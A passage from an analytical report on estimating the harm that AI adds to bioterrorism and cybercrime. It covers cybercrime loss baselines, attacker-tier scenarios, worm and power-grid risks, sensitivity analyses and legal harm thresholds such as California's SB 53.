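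Earlier forecasts are harder to reconcile with these. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts predictions about a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, into yearly rates. For 2023 to 2030, the rates are 0.04% for superforecasters and 0.18% for experts. If the experts in both exercises were right, about 60% of human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths would kill over 80 million. In a lognormal distribution with Righetti's interval for severity, fewer than one in a thousand would. The two exercises had different experts and question wording, but such a large discrepancy suggests that the 2025 medians may be similar partly because of how the researchers framed the questions and whom they asked.

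Superforecasters and experts also disagreed more in the earlier exercise, a forecasting tournament that FRI held in 2022. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than experts did, though the two groups gave almost the same answer for natural disease.

The estimates that do agree are not independent. Righetti's reviewers had read the draft, including its numbers and reasons, before they gave their own estimates, and people tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen. Righetti acknowledges this *anchoring* and accepts it as a tradeoff for giving reviewers more information. The reviewers also made quick estimates before reading the evidence for each input. Comparing those with their final answers would show how far the draft had moved them, but the published results include only the final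 answers.

The survey's participants had no such anchor, but Righetti helped write the survey and used its answers to set or check several inputs. FRI chose the five superforecasters who later reviewed the model because they had given high-quality answers in the same survey, although Righetti did not know their views when selecting them. If the survey's participants overestimated how many people with bachelor's degrees could make a virus, the same error would appear in their forecasts, in Righetti's model and probably in the reviewers' answers, so any similarity among the three results would reflect a shared mistake.

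The survey's forecast of total risk is better evidence than its answers about individual inputs, because Righetti says the model's 0.15% was calculated first, without knowledge of the survey's 0.3%. Both estimates still depend on expert opinion about an event that has never happened, and on the same short list of people who have tried to use biological weapons.

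## Cybercrime estimates worked through

An estimate of the harm AI adds to cybercrime can start from losses that victims have already suffered. Nobody has a full count of those losses, and published totals range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. A modeller who multiplies one of these totals by an AI effect carries its error into the result.

### The $500 billion baseline

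In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own estimate of $500 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues use. It includes $200 billion that criminals take from individuals, $200 billion that businesses and public bodies lose or spend on recovery, and $100 billion spent on prevention. They leave out lost sales, stolen designs and damaged reputations, which are harder to measure.

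The business part starts from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 companies.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Businesses that had a breach or attack within a year | 43% |
| × share of those with a harmful outcome | 16% |
| × average cost of the worst incident | £8,260 |
| × dollars per pound | 1.28 |
| = average cost per business | $726 |
| × cost of all incidents relative to the worst one | 3 |
| × UK businesses with employees | 1.4 million |
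| × whole UK economy relative to its private sector | 1.8 |
| × world economy relative to the UK's | 32 |
| = world total | $176 billion, rounded to $200 billion |

The factor of 3 is a guess. The survey recorded only the cost of each company's worst incident, while the average attacked company reported about 20 attacks a year. If the other attacks cost nothing, the factor would be 1 and the world total about $59 billion. If they all cost as much as the worst one, the factor would be 20 and the total almost $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a low value because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage. Still, the range of totals from varying this factor alone is wider than their 90% interval for all cybercrime, $100 billion to $1 trillion.

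The average cost per incident is also uncertain. Fewer than 80 companies with 250 or more employees gave cost data. Some companies in that size class have over 100,000 employees, so the average may depend on whether the sample happened to include one of them.

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up a 2020 survey in which about 10,000 American adults reported their experience of six kinds of cybercrime. For prevention, they put worldwide security spending in 2024 at $200 billion, based on market research firms' figures of $155 billion to $244 billion. They assumed that half of it went to prevention.

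Losses reported to the FBI, $16.6 billion in 2024, are about a thirtieth of the $500 billion. Most of the complaints come from the United States, and a former head of the FBI's complaint centre said that only 10–12% of American victims file one. The FBI also mainly records money that criminals took, and leaves out most of the cost of recovery and prevention. A simple correction for the first two gaps gives:

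$16.6 billion × 10 for unreported crime × 3.8 for the rest of the world ≈ $630 billion

This estimate is more than the $500 billion total, although it covers only direct losses. The three-part estimate puts direct losses at about $275 billion, with $200 billion for individuals and $75 billion for businesses. The two methods would give the same figure for direct losses if victims reported about 23% of losses by value. That is plausible, because people are probably more likely to report large losses. If victims reported 90%, the FBI data would imply only $70 billion.

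The totals in the trillions come from methods that do not measure the actual annual cost of cybercrime. One of RAND's 2018 models reaches $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world output, by applying the losses from some 900 unusually costly incidents to every company in the same industries. Another counts everything attackers could destroy if they succeeded everywhere, without accounting for how likely that is.

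On a baseline of $500 billion, a 0.2% increase adds $1 billion a year, a 2% increase adds $10 billion and a 20% increase adds $100 billion. The last figure is the level of damage at which OpenAI begins to track a capability under its safety framework. These totals hold only if prevention spending, which is $100 billion of the baseline, grows at the same rate as crime. If only the other $400 billion grew, a 20% increase would add $80 billion.

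### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues started from particular attacks instead of a world total. In models published in December 2025, they rank attackers by *operational capacity* (OC), a five-step RAND scale based on the most demanding operation an attacker can carry out. Halstead and Righetti (2026) use the same scale in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, and the rough counts of attackers below come from their small survey of experts and forecasters.

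| Tier | Largest operation | Attackers worldwide | Scenarios in the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | about 1 million | Phishing |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | Data theft; break-ins to sell access to other criminals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | 100–1,000 | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
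| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | 10–50 | Sabotage of small infrastructure; sabotage of large infrastructure |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support | about 5 | Espionage |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues multiplied the four factors (actors, attempts per actor, success probability and damage per success) in three cases. In the baseline, attackers get no real benefit from AI. In the current-AI case, attackers have the best models of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench and OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of the real software flaws in BountyBench. In the saturated case, AI can solve every task in both benchmarks. All attackers have full access to the AI, with no safeguards.

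The saturated case already partly applies. Anterola and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the best models solved about 93% of Cybench but were still far from saturating BountyBench.

Current AI raised expected annual harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage. Phishing had the largest proportional increase, for which the AI models that stood in for experts cited help with writing personalized messages and gathering information about targets. In the saturated case, expected harm was well above the level for current AI.

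To see which factor was responsible, Murray and colleagues took logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. When every factor rises, each one's share of the increase is:

share = ln(multiple for that factor) / sum of ln(multiple) over all factors

Suppose AI doubles the number of actors, multiplies the success probability by 1.5 and multiplies damage by 1.2. Expected harm rises 3.6-fold, and on a log scale the three factors account for 54%, 32% and 14% of the increase. When Murray and colleagues applied this method to the nine scenarios, no factor dominated in all of them. A factor that drove most of the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even fall.

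AI did not consistently favour attackers with low or high skill. In the ransomware scenarios, it increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but barely increased the number targeting large ones. In the infrastructure scenarios, the number of attackers rose faster at large facilities, but successful attacks rose more at small ones.

Nine scenarios could easily be too few to show such a pattern. The lowest and highest tiers have one scenario each, and the type of attack changes along with the attacker, so a difference between phishing and espionage could come from the attack or the attacker. Eight of the nine scenarios also rely only on simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

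### The July 2026 calculation

Anterola and colleagues put dollar figures on the added harm. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack in five tiers, AT1 to AT5, adapted from the RAND scale. They then estimated how many extra attempts AI would cause if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public API:

added harm = baseline attempts × extra share from AI × success probability of the extra attempts × loss per success

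| Tier and kind of attack | Attempts a year | Success | Loss per success | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Their success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: phishing, account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| AT1: low-skill intrusion | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| AT2: business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
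| AT2: ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| AT3: ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| AT3: data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| AT4: unknown flaws, well-defended targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $25bn | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| AT4: attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35bn | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
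| AT5: critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18bn | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| AT5: national-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12bn | 2% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Total | | | | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

For low-skill intrusion, a 15% increase adds 3 million attempts a year. If 12% of those succeed, 360,000 more victims lose $20,000 each, or $7.2 billion in all. None of these crimes would make the news on its own. AT1 and AT2 account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total, while AT4 and AT5 account for about $0.25 billion. The success probabilities in AT4 and AT5, the two upper tiers, are so low because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would mostly tempt less able newcomers to try attacks beyond their ability.

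Anterola and colleagues call all these inputs illustrative. They chose the attempts, success probabilities and losses so that the baseline column would add up to $500 billion. The dominance of the lower tiers is therefore an assumption rather than a finding. They also deferred the Monte Carlo simulation that would have given the total a range.

The table's row for national-scale compromises assumes twelve attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, which implies 1.2 compromises a year at $10 billion each. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of NotPetya, plausibly the most damaging cyberattack ever, at about $10 billion. The table therefore implies more than one attack on that scale every year, but the world has seen only one. This hardly affects the estimate of added harm, because AI contributes almost nothing in that row, but it suggests that the way the table divides baseline harm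 among its rows is unreliable.

A more important choice concerns existing attackers. The calculation gives the higher success probability only to the extra attempts, so criminals who were already active gain nothing from AI. If their success in low-skill intrusion also rose from 10% to 12%, the added harm would be:

23 million × 12% × $20,000 − $40 billion = $15.2 billion

That is more than double the $7.2 billion. The same change in all six rows of AT1 to AT3 would raise the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

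The 60% in AT3 is probably too high. It comes from a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimates for each stage of an attack, they got 8.4%. They present this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% would lower the estimate of added harm in AT3 from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Anterola and colleagues also assume AI gives defenders no benefit. They consider this assumption least realistic in AT1 and AT2, where email providers and security firms already use AI widely. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm in those tiers, and to $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of it.

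The $67.9 billion estimate uses a world without AI as its baseline, so it includes more than the effect of releasing Mythos Preview. By the same method, earlier models that could never complete the simulated attack already add $49.9 billion. Mythos Preview adds another $18 billion, all of it in AT3. A company deciding whether to release such a model would start from the $18 billion.

The comparison with California's $1 billion threshold is also loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas their total comes mostly from small crimes spread over a year. Their firmest claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. It holds at both ends of the baseline's 90% interval, where the total would be $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion.

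### Worms: one skill and many willing attackers

Halstead and Righetti studied how fairly ordinary hackers could cause a single enormous loss with a *worm*, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. They looked at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, such as NotPetya and WannaCry, which both spread in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion. It stopped after seven hours because its code contained an accidental off switch. They think a worst-case version of either worm could have cost around $100 billion.

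Halstead and Righetti argue that many people would release such a worm but few are able to. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, and the recent major worms have come from states. They think the main obstacle is now the skill of writing an *elite exploit*, which is code that can take over a widely used program remotely without the victim doing anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published several elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya.

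The leak is good evidence that exploits were the bottleneck, though weaker evidence that this was true for lone hackers. Anyone could have used the published code, but states launched the major worms.

For the AI scenario, Halstead and Righetti imagined a study in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers, the OC2 tier, to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI and it had no safeguards. With 10,000 to 100,000 hackers in that tier, 2,500 to 25,000 more people would be able to develop such exploits.

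They then surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The table gives median answers for 2026. The baseline probabilities follow from the multiples that Halstead and Righetti report.

| | Experts, baseline | Experts, with AI | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm that causes $10 billion or more in damage | 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
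| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Taken at face value, the second row implies added harm of $52 billion a year according to the experts and $23 billion according to the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti doubt the baselines in that row. WannaCry and NotPetya were the only data-damaging worms from 2009 to 2025 to cost $1 billion or more, and their combined cost averages roughly $1 billion a year over that period.

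Very unlikely disasters explain part of the difference. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. If damage in that range averaged $3 trillion, it alone would add almost $3 billion to the expected total. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for one worm, so they would give such outcomes very little weight. But 17 years is a short record for events this rare, and the true average could be well above $1 billion.

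The multiples may be more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, since someone who overestimates the danger from worms may do so both with and without AI. The experts' answers imply that harm with AI would be 4.5 times the harm without it, and the superforecasters' answers imply 3.3 times. Applying these multiples to the historical $1 billion gives added harm of $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which multiplies capability, willingness and damage for the first major worm only, gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

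The survey also implies a rate of successful attacks per capable actor. If worms arrive independently, a rise from 12% to 41% in the chance of at least one means about 0.4 more major worms a year. Dividing that by 2,500 to 25,000 new capable actors gives 16 to 160 successful attacks per million actors. Righetti's central rates for attempts to start an epidemic are 0.3 per million or less. The forecasters seem to expect hackers to be far more willing to release a worm than graduates are to release a virus, which fits the history of worms before 2005. The calculation is rough because it assigns the whole increase to lone hackers, though respondents disagreed about which attackers would be responsible.

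Most of the respondents' answers are now old. Halstead and Righetti ran the survey from July 2025 to January 2026, and the median respondents expected AI to reach the specified level around 2030. A few months later, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws in Firefox, and the model produced 181 working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The new exploits were below elite level, but Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely available model with the same ability would meet their condition.

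Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws, but the delay is in getting users to install the fixes, which AI does less to speed up. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect risk to increase in the first weeks or months after such a model's release, while in the longer term it could rise or fall. An annual figure that assumes the increase lasts all year may be too high.

### The power grid: many skills at once

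A worm spreads by itself, so one capable person can cause damage across the world, but an attack on a power grid works differently. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

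Van der Merwe considered two routes, one in which attackers physically damage important equipment and one in which they start a cascading blackout and keep it going. In both, attackers would need to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, and the limiting factor is their capacity to coordinate this. Neither route has a single technical bottleneck that AI could remove.

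A large number of weak attackers does not meet that requirement, as an invented example shows. Suppose a major blackout occurs only if 50 sites are down on the same day. A thousand separate groups each attack one site on a random day of the year, with a 10% chance of causing a one-day outage. They cause about 100 outages a year, but on an average day only 0.27 sites are down, and the chance that 50 are ever down together is practically zero. If AI raised each group's chance of success to 20%, small outages would double, but the major blackout would remain practically impossible.

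If a single coordinated organisation attacks all 50 sites at once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that every attack works is 0.5% when each has a 90% chance of success, and 61% when each has a 99% chance. The danger is therefore concentrated in the few organisations that already succeed in almost every attack.

The formula for expected annual harm still applies to the grid, but an attempt has to mean the whole coordinated operation. An analyst who counted each intrusion as an attempt and assigned it a fiftieth of $100 billion in damage would estimate $200 billion of harm a year from the thousand weak groups, which actually cause only scattered outages.

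Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably have posed worse dangers in other fields before then. The most capable states may already be able to mount one, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside wartime, so it is unclear whether making such attacks easier for them would change the risk much. Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage look considerably easier, and van der Merwe suggests they may be a more useful threshold.

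### Why attack counts do not isolate AI's effect

An analyst could check these estimates against later records of attacks. In a hypothetical example, companies report 200 breaches a month to a country's privacy regulator in the spring and 1,000 a month in the autumn, after better AI models have come out. The largest AI-driven increase in successful attacks in Anterola and colleagues' table is 24%, which would raise 200 reports to about 250. They warned that their attack volumes could be too low if AI agents began launching attacks at machine speed. If AI caused most of the fivefold rise, that warning would be justified, at least for this kind of breach.

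Chance would not explain a fivefold rise, but causes other than AI could. One flaw in a widely used product can lead to hundreds of breaches in a few weeks, and one breach at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. Companies might also look harder for intrusions, or report them more readily, after news of AI attacks. Comparing two seasons would not show when the rise began, so it could not show whether the rise followed the release of a particular model.

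A count of reports also doesn't measure losses. If most of the additional breaches were minor, reports could rise fivefold while harm rose only slightly.

Even a reliable count of attacks in which criminals used AI would not measure the added harm, because many of those criminals would have attacked anyway. If every phishing gang adopted AI and their combined takings rose by 10%, AI would be involved in all of their crimes but account for only about 9% of the losses. To isolate AI's effect, an analyst would need to know what similar attackers achieved without it over the same period, which gets harder as more attackers adopt it.

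Lukosiute and colleagues expected total losses to be measured too poorly to reveal an effect of AI. They proposed tracking other signs, including AI-written code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the number of people that fraud operations employ. The last may be the most informative of these three, because if a gang uses AI to defraud the same number of victims with fewer workers, investigators can count the reduction.

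## Which assumptions change the result

A sensitivity test shows how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. Analysts can change one input and hold the rest fixed, change several together, or estimate how much of the result's total uncertainty comes from each input. An input that has little effect in one of these tests may largely determine the result in another.

### Changing one input

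Multiplying Righetti's central baseline values gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year. The table shows the result of moving one input at a time to the bottom or top of its 90% interval.

| Input changed | 90% interval | Deaths a year at the bottom | Deaths a year at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million, biology PhDs | 0.03–3 | 1,300 | 31,000 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 160 | 16,000 |
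| Attempts per million, STEM bachelors | 0.003–0.3 | 3,400 | 11,000 |
| Laboratory success, biology PhDs | 5–50% | 1,800 | 8,600 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 10–40% | 2,000 | 8,100 |
| Laboratory success, STEM bachelors | 0.1–4% | 3,400 | 6,400 |

Of the six inputs, trials with beginners come closest to measuring the one in the last row. That input has the smallest effect because people with bachelor's degrees account for only a fifth of the baseline risk.

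The group whose attempt rate most affects expected deaths changes once AI has helped the novices. At baseline, a tenfold rise in the PhDs' attempt rate multiplies expected deaths by 7.7, and the same rise among people with bachelor's degrees multiplies them by 2.7. In the scenario with more capable AI, a tenfold rise multiplies expected deaths by 2.9 for PhDs and 6.4 for people with bachelor's degrees. An analyst who used the baseline test to choose what to research next might study the wrong group.

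Anterola and colleagues test one input in their cyber calculation, the $500 billion baseline, at both ends of its 90% interval. The table gives the added harm per year, in billions of dollars, from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Form of release | Baseline of $100bn | Baseline of $500bn | Baseline of $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
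| Public API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Every figure rises in proportion to the baseline. The baseline is very uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't change the verdict on public access. Added harm would fall below $1 billion only if the true baseline were under $7.4 billion, less than half the losses victims reported to the FBI in 2024.

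For vetted customers, the result stays under $1 billion in all three columns, but the test holds the exposure factors fixed. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting cuts exposure to 0.1% for the least skilled attackers, 0.9% for those who target large firms and 9% for the most capable. The 0.9% is a guess, and raising it to 5% would bring added harm at the central baseline to $1.05 billion, which would reverse the conclusion. They call the result for vetted customers sensitive to calibration.

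### Changing several inputs together

Changing one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. In Righetti's simulations for people with bachelor's degrees, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year only when laboratory success and the attempt rate both rise.

Raising laboratory success from 1% to 10% adds about 7,000 deaths a year, and raising the attempt rate from 0.03 per million to 1 per million adds about 25,000. Making both changes adds about 259,000, because there are ten times as many capable people and each is about 33 times as likely to try, which results in 333 times as many capable attempts.

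A joint test does not show how likely the combination is. One attempt per million is more than three times the top of Righetti's 90% interval for this group. With both inputs at the top of their intervals, 4% and 0.3 per million, the total is about 34,000 deaths a year. If the inputs were independent, the chance of both exceeding those values would be one in 400. The true chance is probably higher, because people who expect to succeed have more reason to try.

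### Dividing up the uncertainty

Variance is a measure of how widely a quantity varies. When a model multiplies independent lognormal inputs, the variances of their logarithms add up to the variance of the logarithm of the result. Working with logarithms treats a doubling and a halving as errors of equal size. Each input's share of the total is:

share = (ln(top ÷ bottom))² / sum of (ln(top ÷ bottom))² over all inputs

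where top and bottom are the ends of the 90% interval. For the PhDs' attempt rate, (ln 100)² is 21.2. The six inputs for that group sum to 55.8, so the attempt rate's share is 38%.

Righetti does not publish such a breakdown. The shares below come from a separate calculation based on the published intervals. It uses a lognormal distribution for every input, although Righetti fits a different curve to percentages.

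| Input | PhDs: top ÷ bottom | PhDs: share | Bachelors: top ÷ bottom | Bachelors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 100 | 38% | 100 | 33% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100 | 38% | 100 | 33% |
| Laboratory success | 10 | 10% | 40 | 21% |
| Number of people | 10 | 10% | 4 | 3% |
| Operational success | 2.5 | 2% | 7 | 6% |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 4 | 3% | 4 | 3% |

AI tests try to measure laboratory success, the quantity that AI changes most directly, but for each group, another quantity adds more uncertainty to the estimate. For people with bachelor's degrees, the 90% interval for expected deaths spans a factor of about 2,900. Perfect knowledge of their laboratory success would narrow it to a factor of about 1,200, and perfect knowledge of their attempt rate would narrow it to about 675. No trial measures laboratory success perfectly. The interval for the internet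 group in Hong and colleagues' trial spanned a factor of five, and measuring laboratory success that precisely here would leave expected deaths uncertain by a factor of about 1,400.

Righetti also names the PhDs' attempt rate and the severity of the worst epidemics as the main reasons for the wide intervals. Severity matters even more when the three education groups are combined. Its interval spans a factor of 100, compared with 70 for the yearly chance of an epidemic, so it accounts for about 54% of the variance in deaths. All three groups share the same severity, but errors in their attempt rates partly cancel if those errors are independent. If Righetti has misjudged people's willingness to attack in general, the errors will not cancel and the attempt rate's share will be larger.

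A trial is more useful for estimating how many times AI multiplies a group's expected harm than for estimating how many deaths it adds. The multiple is the group's expected harm with AI divided by its expected harm without AI, so every input that AI leaves unchanged cancels out. A rise in laboratory success from 1% to 11% therefore multiplies the bachelors' part of the risk by 11 whatever their attempt rate, provided AI doesn't change that rate. The same rise adds about 780 deaths a year if the attempt rate is at the bottom of its interval and 78,000 if it is at the top.

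These shares depend on the intervals, which are judgements. An estimator who is overconfident about an input gives it a narrow interval, which makes the input look unimportant. This may have happened with the chance that a release starts an epidemic. Survey participants split into two camps on whether a design capable of causing an epidemic exists, yet the interval runs only from 10% to 40%. Widening it to run from 1% to 60% would raise this input's share for PhDs from 3% to 24%.

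### Harm thresholds

An uncertain estimate can still support a firm decision if its whole range falls on one side of the limit. California's SB 53 sets its limits for a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The law covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to such an incident, according to the bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of such risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

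Anterola and colleagues report the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. They add that California penalises developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, not for exceeding a shared limit on harm.

Companies set their own thresholds for catastrophic or severe harm. Jackson and colleagues report in their Berkeley paper that xAI's framework classifies events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. Righetti notes that OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

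Expected annual harm is an average over many possible events, so it doesn't measure the likelihood of a single large incident. In the cyber calculation, AI adds $67.9 billion a year in expected harm, but only two of the ten kinds of attack, those on critical infrastructure and those on a national scale, have an average loss above $1 billion per success. AI adds 1.2 attempts a year of the first kind, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 attempts a year of the second, each with a 0.1% chance. Together, these produce 0.0026 additional successes a year, or about one every 380 years.

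The true number of billion-dollar incidents would be higher, because losses vary around their averages. AI also adds 0.35 successful attacks through suppliers a year, with an average loss of $500 million, and some of those would exceed $1 billion.

For rare attacks, the mismatch is reversed. An attack with a yearly chance of one in a thousand of killing 100 people adds only 0.1 expected deaths a year, but if it happened, it would kill twice as many people as the law's threshold. The law sets no minimum probability for an incident to count as a material risk. A regulator who tolerated a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident would accept $10 million of expected annual harm, so a limit of $1 billion a year in expected harm would be a hundred times more lenient.

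Righetti concludes that the scenario with more capable AI meets OpenAI's definition. The 14,000 expected deaths a year amount to "thousands" if an annual average is the right measure. The case on money is weaker because the added harm of about $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions", and all of it is a value placed on lives, not economic damage.

If the limit is $100 billion a year in added harm, with deaths valued as Righetti values them, the conclusion depends on how the analyst summarises the uncertainty. The difference between Righetti's two medians is worth $105 billion, barely over the limit, while the difference in means is worth roughly $600 billion. If every attempt rate were a tenth as high, the difference in medians would fall to about $10 billion. A tenfold error in the attempt rates is within the baseline 90% intervals for PhDs and for people with bachelor's degrees.

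The $105 billion estimate would fall below a limit of $1 billion a year only if the attempt rates were about a hundred times too high. More research on attempt rates could therefore change the answer for the higher limit but probably not for this one.

Better estimates cannot settle where the limit should be. Jackson and colleagues call defining intolerable risk "a societal, not statistical, challenge". They add that people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks have little control over the risk, and that public opinion takes time to change safety standards.

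### Two verdicts on biology

Righetti argues that a scenario this severe would warrant targeted safeguards, such as filtering conversations, removing dangerous material from training data, and limiting access. Righetti compares this response to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars, and adds that governments should weigh tens of thousands of expected deaths a year against other public health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

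Anterola and colleagues find the biological evidence too thin to set a numerical floor, a minimum trigger for safeguards that would apply to every company. They argue that analysts can check the number of cyberattacks, their success rate and the losses against records, but nobody has observed any of the three for a sophisticated modern biological attack. Experts can refine their biological estimates, but no data can show that the estimates are wrong, so Anterola and colleagues give no values for attempts or deaths. They also found no biological test that covers a whole attack, has been validated across companies and is still hard enough to distinguish new models.

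The two positions are compatible because Righetti asks what a decision-maker should believe if a trial found a ten-point gain in laboratory success, while Anterola and colleagues ask what an outside auditor could check in the same way at every company. A yearly risk of 1%, uncertain by a factor of 85, can justify precautions, but it would make a poor legal limit because two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

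Even if nobody estimates how many people would try to misuse a model, the company still has to decide whether to release it, and its decision implies some view of that number. Others can't challenge that view unless someone writes it down.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a future biological floor might look like. It would require safeguards when AI multiplies the success probability by more than a set amount, for example two, "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios". This could mean that the 90th percentile of the simulated gains must exceed two, or that 90% of simulations must exceed two. Suppose the central estimate is a 1.5-fold gain, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 3.35. A tenth of simulations would exceed 2.8, so the floor would apply on the first reading. It would not apply on the second, because far fewer than 90% of simulations would exceed two. Greater uncertainty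 makes the floor easier to reach on the first reading and harder on the second.

The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose applies when a model completes the simulated 32-step network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of estimated harm. They require the lower end of an exact statistical interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But a single success is enough to meet that condition, since one success in ten runs gives an interval from 0.25% to 44.5%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of reaching the floor in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred. The number of runs therefore matters as much as the rule, and Anterola and colleagues want it fixed in advance.

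### Multiply the parts or ask for the total

Every calculation so far assumes that multiplying components is a good way to estimate harm. The critic who urged SaferAI's researchers to ask experts directly for total damage argues that, in cybercrime, multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage adds little to what an expert already knows. This differs from a nuclear plant, where engineers can learn a great deal by combining the failure rates of known parts.

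The best argument for direct judgement is that a model may leave out something that changes the answer by a large factor. For example, governments might step in once losses grew, or defenders might use the same AI to find flaws first. Better estimates of the model's existing components cannot correct for such an omission, but an expert who considers the whole situation might. Experts can also use everything they know about an AI system, while SaferAI's models link its abilities to risk through only two benchmarks.

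The best reason to split the estimate into components is that most evidence concerns only part of the problem. Statistics on graduates help estimate the number of people, and a laboratory trial helps estimate the success rate, but neither directly gives a number of deaths. When new evidence arrives, an analyst can replace one input and recalculate. A component model also shows where a safeguard would help most, which a single total cannot. In SaferAI's ransomware model for small firms, estimated risk depended much more on scores for finding real software flaws than on scores for hacking puzzles, so better tests of finding real flaws would be more useful.

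Nuclear safety offers some support for this view. A 1975 study of American reactors drew heavy criticism for its probability estimates, but it identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident developed from events of that kind.

Which method is more accurate depends on the size of the errors. Suppose a model has six inputs and experts are typically wrong by a factor of three on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 15:

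3^√6 ≈ 15

If six estimates are each wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 15. Direct judgement is then better only if experts can estimate the total more closely than that. If all six errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 729.

There is little evidence on which method does better in practice. SaferAI's researchers point to a textbook on expert judgement that cites three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, in favour of breaking questions down. They accept that those results may not apply to AI risk.

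Righetti's eleven reviewers used both methods. Several gave overall judgements that differed from the product of their own inputs, but Righetti found the model generally a good approximation. This is weak support for the component method, because the reviewers saw the product before giving their overall judgement.

Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms is evidence against relying on direct judgement. The median expert's baseline was about 15 times the average loss since 2009, a large gap for a quantity with even a short historical record.

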